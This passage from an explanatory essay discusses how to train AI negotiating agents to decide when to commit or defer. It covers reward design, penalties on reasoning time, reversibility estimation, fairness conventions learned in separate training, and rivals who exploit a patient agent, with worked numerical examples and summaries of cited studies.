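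If a simulator lets a buyer commit to 240 and then pay 250 without penalty, the buyer will learn that committing carries no risk and will commit too early when commitments are binding.

### Rewarding the decision

A simulator can also score the buyer's timing directly. When the buyer commits, the simulator saves the negotiation, runs many copies in which the buyer thinks first, and averages their payoffs. The reward for committing is its payoff minus that average. This would be −9.5 at a risk of 10% and +12.5 at a risk of 50%. The buyer gets a clear signal at the moment of the decision, even if it never chose to wait.

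The copies have to use the information well. If they demand 60 whatever they learn, the simulator will calculate the value of waiting as 56 and reward the buyer for not waiting. A builder who knows the best policy in the simulation can have the copies follow it.

*When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026), a formal model of choices whose options may expire while information improves, separates what an agent loses by delaying from what it gains by adapting to what it learns. At a 10% risk that the option expires, a buyer that waits and still demands 60 expects 56, so the delay loses it 4. Adapting its demand adds 13.5. At a 50% risk, the delay loses 20 and adapting adds only 7.5. A builder who records both figures can see whether an agent is misjudging the risk or failing to use the information.

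An agent trained by comparing each commitment with the best possible result in hindsight would learn to wait too often. A buyer that knew the rival bid from the start would get 75 on average, so committing at once would always seem to lose 15, even at a 50% risk, where it is the right choice.

*PACE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on a related choice, how many moves to make before looking at the result, by comparing alternatives from the same decision point. One task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them back. In one level, a model that always made four moves at a time pushed a box into a corner and could no longer win. The trained model looked again right after the risky push, then made several safe moves at once.

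Across seven settings, the trained model succeeded 3.1 to 15.6 percentage points more often than the best policy of replanning after a fixed number of moves, and it planned less often. The gain was smallest in Sokoban. The study shows that a model can learn to look more often when a mistake would be hard to undo, but it didn't test this with anyone competing against the model while it looked.

### Putting a price on thinking

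An agent trained with no penalty for computing may learn to think too long, so its builder can reduce the reward slightly for each step. The penalty has to match what the delay and the computing actually cost the principal. If the builder subtracts 10 for an inquiry that is free, waiting at a 10% risk seems to be worth 59.5, and the buyer learns to commit at once.

Li and colleagues set a fixed budget for how many times their model could plan, instead of penalizing it for planning. The model got no reward for success if it used up the budget before finishing. Its input never included the remaining budget, but its advantage persisted when they tested it with larger budgets. A negotiator would need to be given the time left, because the right moment to commit depends on it.

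Much of a model's reasoning may come after it has settled on an action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) stopped models at points throughout their reasoning and made them choose an action. The preferred action changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning.

This suggests that a penalty on thinking could remove many steps without affecting the result. It doesn't mean that a builder can cut all reasoning in half, because an agent can't be sure at the time that its latest change of mind is the last, and some changes make the decision worse.

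An agent may also learn to pause without reconsidering. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) describes agents that settle on one interpretation early and fail to revise it when new evidence arrives. If a negotiator has already settled on demanding 60, training it to wait only exposes it to pre-emption.

### Estimating what can't be undone

An agent with many tools may not know which actions bind it. For example, a deposit may be refundable, while a short confirmation message creates a contract. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn et al., 2021) proposes a way for an agent to learn this from experience.

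*Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) describes a way to detect irreversible changes. A neural network receives pairs of events in random order and learns to predict which came first. When a glass breaks, the whole glass always comes before the broken one, so the order is easy to predict. The order is harder to predict for a bouncing ball, which could be at the top or the bottom first. The method treats a change as irreversible when the network predicts the order with confidence.

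Training can use this estimate to penalize each irreversible action by a fixed amount, or a filter can use it to block such actions entirely. In a task where a cart has to balance a pole, an agent that moved at random achieved the maximum score of 50,000 with the filter, while standard trained agents typically scored below 3,000. In Sokoban, the penalty helped an agent get stuck less often. About half the levels can't be solved without an irreversible push, and the agent still solved nearly all of them.

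Negotiation is harder for this method because many harmless events happen in a fixed order. Greetings come before prices, and a buyer's offers usually rise. The network might therefore learn to classify a buyer's move from 230 to 240 as irreversible, although nothing prevents the buyer from going back to 230.

A fixed penalty also works badly when every good outcome requires a binding step. Suppose the buyer loses 30 points whenever it commits, now or later, and there is a 50% risk that the seller will commit first if the buyer waits. Committing at once is worth 30, while waiting is worth 32.5 because the buyer avoids the penalty whenever the seller commits first. The buyer therefore learns to let itself be pre-empted. A filter would be worse, since it would stop the buyer from committing at all.

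A learned estimate of reversibility is more useful as a signal to think again. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) used one to decide when a learning agent should ask a human for help. A negotiator could ask its principal before any step that looks irreversible, if the delay is worth the risk.

*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes the 2021 method for judging reversibility only over a fixed period, which can miss actions that take a long time to reverse, and for applying a single threshold everywhere. The newer method keeps a running estimate of reversibility from the agent's experience and can return the agent to an earlier state after a bad move. This works in a simulator during training, but in a real negotiation the seller will remember an offer even if the agent withdraws it.

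### Agents trained apart

Training can also commit an agent to one idea of fairness before it meets anyone. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied games in which two players get nothing unless they choose the same arrangement. In one game, the first arrangement gives them 4 and 1, and the second gives each of them 2. The first has the larger total and the second is more equal, so there is a reasonable case for either.

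Agents that trained together learned to choose the same arrangement, but those that trained separately under different principles often failed to cooperate when they met. These failures did not happen in games with only one obvious way to cooperate.

Self-play can make early commitment look safer than it is. Copies of one agent share the same idea of fairness, so their demands seldom clash and they have little reason to learn about each other before committing. A builder should pair the agent with opponents that someone else trained, as well as with copies of itself.

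Stastny and colleagues then built agents that could switch principles when they saw the other player following a different one. Cooperation improved, and in the simpler game it failed only when the two agents had no principle in common. But a flexible agent could be exploited, because a rival that knows it is flexible has no reason to compromise. If the first player will accept either arrangement and the second insists on equality, the first gets 2 instead of 4, which is still better than nothing.

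### If rivals know that the agent is patient

The same problem arises with timing. If sellers know that a buyer's agent usually delays committing so it can think, they can commit first. *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that learning agents exploit opponents who concede on a timetable, so a program may learn to exploit such a habit without being told about it.

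Suppose ordinary sellers pre-empt the buyer 10% of the time, but sellers that have studied the buyer's agent always do. Once the second group makes up more than about 19% of sellers, the overall risk of pre-emption exceeds 27% and waiting is no longer worthwhile.

The agent should learn to respond to the risk that a seller will commit early, rather than always wait. When it sees more sellers committing early, it should commit at once, which secures 60. An agent that always waited would get only 20 from every seller that had studied it.

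This limits the buyer's loss but may not discourage the sellers. When the buyer thinks first and learns the rival bid, the seller gets 10 or 40, depending on that bid, an average of 25. When the buyer commits to 240 at once, the seller gets 40 whatever the rival bid is. Sellers as a group therefore gain by making the buyer hasty, even after the buyer has stopped letting them commit first.

The buyer can avoid this if the simulator also lets it commit partially. It could cap its price at 240 immediately, think, and lower the cap to 210 if the rival bid turns out to be low, as in the earlier example of a spending limit that can only fall. Sellers that can see the cap gain nothing by committing to 280. Without such a cap, the buyer could refuse unfair demands at random, but it would have to learn this against sellers that change their demands in response. Otherwise, training would teach it to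 accept.

The builder should train the agent against rivals that are learning to exploit it, and keep updating those rivals as the agent improves. Training also has to include slower rivals, or the agent will learn to commit immediately against everyone.
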